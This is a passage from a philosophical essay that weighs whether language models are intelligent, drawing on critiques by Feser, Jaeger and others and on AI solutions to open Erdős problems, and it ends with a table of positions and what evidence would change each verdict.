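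Daniel Story, another philosopher commenting there, found an inconsistency in the commentary. Chen and colleagues accuse people who think intelligence requires a body of an anthropocentric bias, but their own definition is based on the tasks that humans can do, some of which involve controlling a body. Story argues that the alien on the radio may be intelligent but doesn't meet this definition. Chen and colleagues could reply that they wrote "almost all", but their definition gives no way to decide which human abilities to leave out. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from discussing general intelligence to using the label "artificial general intelligence".

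Edward Feser, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, thinks that defining intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do begs the question. A miner can't prove he has found gold by defining gold as a yellow metal, because fool's gold is yellow too. Likewise, if a mere simulation of intelligence could do almost all these tasks, doing them doesn't settle whether a machine is intelligent. Feser adds that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just the tasks that require intelligence. He would define intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one to another.

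The miner's mistake is real, and Feser's objection to the definition seems fair. He has more trouble showing that computers can only simulate. He compares them to stage magicians, whose sleight of hand isn't the kind of thing that could produce real magic. Computers, he argues, respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meanings. But a simulation sometimes does the very thing it simulates. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a program that simulates somebody adding two numbers does produce their sum. We would need to know whether reasoning is more like a storm or more like addition. Neurons also respond only to the physical properties of the signals they receive, so Feser's argument works only if human thought is more than the activity of neurons. He believes it is, but a reader who doesn't has no reason to accept his conclusion.

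### Whose goals?

The biologist Johannes Jaeger calls artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry" because of where its goals come from, not because of the quality of its answers. He thinks living things can have their own goals because they make and repair themselves. An algorithm works on a problem that somebody else has defined, towards a target that somebody else has supplied. Jaeger concludes that so-called AI agents only mimic agency, and he considers it extremely unlikely that programs of this kind will ever achieve general intelligence.

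The organisational account implies that today's models lose nothing when they fail, which fits Jaeger's premise. It is less clear why this should prevent them from being intelligent. A student who finds an ingenious solution to an exam question shows intelligence, even though the teacher set the question. Jaeger could reply that the student made the goal her own, perhaps because she wants to go to university. That may be why she tried, but her solution would be just as ingenious if she had been bored and only doing as she was told.

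Chen and colleagues accepted in their commentary that language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted. They compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked. Will Conner objected on Daily Nous that this isn't much of an argument. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires applying knowledge across different fields, forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. Conner's requirement is easier to test than Jaeger's, because a system could meet it without keeping itself alive. The oracle is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires having one's own goals. It is less persuasive about general intelligence, because an oracle that never had to decide what to work on would lack an ability that most people use every day.

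### Problems that nobody had solved

Following Maudlin's argument about evidence, we can look for answers that a system couldn't have found in its training text. The hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős are useful for this, but someone has to check that a problem really is unsolved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced on Christmas Day 2025 that a language model had solved one. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper.

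In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a more careful test, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting among those still open in August. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It worked without human help or internet access, though it could search a collection of papers dated up to 2022. It had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

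An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts, some with larger budgets. Together, those five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

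One of the five problems, dating from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections from the set have the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

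This result is hard to explain as imitation of what people say, because Erdős had said the opposite. The same is true of an earlier success in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of his that mathematicians had generally believed, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended accepting the paper "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it to a leading journal.

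Copying a stored proof also seems unlikely. No solution to any of the 68 conjectures was known in August, and the models Epoch AI tested were trained on data from before then. Astra proved one conjecture in all four of its attempts, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think the four proofs contain three distinct arguments. Blind guessing seems no more likely. A program guessing a 1,000-character proof from 100 possible characters would have 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings to choose from, far more than the number of entries in Block's table.

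The novelty of the proofs is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method. Experts will need time to judge which of the five contain significant new ideas. But human mathematicians also build on known methods, so requiring a machine to use none would set a standard that almost no human meets.

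Astra's failures are also hard to interpret, because it may have found correct arguments that it couldn't write in Lean within the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites the unit-distance result, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Even so, the successes come from a few areas of mathematics, so they are much better evidence of depth than of the breadth that Chen and colleagues require.

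People also set the standard for all these proofs by choosing the problems. They still have to check the formal statements and judge whether the results matter, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out about an earlier group of results. The test measures only whether a system can solve problems, and mathematicians often find it harder to come up with a good problem than to solve one.

The proofs are strong evidence against the claim that language models only repeat what people have written. They have little bearing on Searle's argument, since a man with a long enough rulebook could have written them without understanding any mathematics. Jaeger could likewise point out that Astra had nothing to lose if it failed.

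### What would change the verdict?

The table gives the verdict each position implies for language models as of late 2026. Where a philosopher wrote before such models existed, the verdict comes from applying his condition to them.

| Position | Condition | Verdict on a current language model | Finding that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Its abilities are about as broad and deep as a person's | Intelligent | It fails in many fields once the problems are unlike its training text |
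| Choi | One fixed mechanism gives correct answers over an unlimited range | Knows its domains | Its correct answers run out where its training examples do |
| Ryle | It applies standards, notices its lapses and learns from them | Partly intelligent, since it can correct itself in a conversation but usually keeps the same weights afterwards | Corrections in one conversation lastingly improve its later work |
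| Brandom | It keeps track of claims, and others hold it to its own | Not yet a full participant | It defends or withdraws claims consistently, and people hold it responsible instead of its owner |
| Block | It processes information in the right kind of way | Undecided, though it isn't a lookup table | Researchers work out how it reaches new answers, and find either reasoning or a patchwork of stored replies |
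| Maudlin | It reaches its answers in ways appropriately similar to ours | Not intelligent | Researchers find that brains and models solve problems in similar ways |
| Searle | It has the causal powers by which brains produce understanding | Only simulates understanding | The computer itself turns out to have those powers, whatever program it runs |
| Feser | It forms concepts, combines them into propositions and reasons with them | Only simulates intelligence | No test result would be enough; somebody would have to show that a computer can respond to meanings |
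| Jaeger | It makes and maintains itself, and so has goals of its own | Only mimics agency | Engineers build a machine that has to keep itself in existence and gets its goals from doing so |
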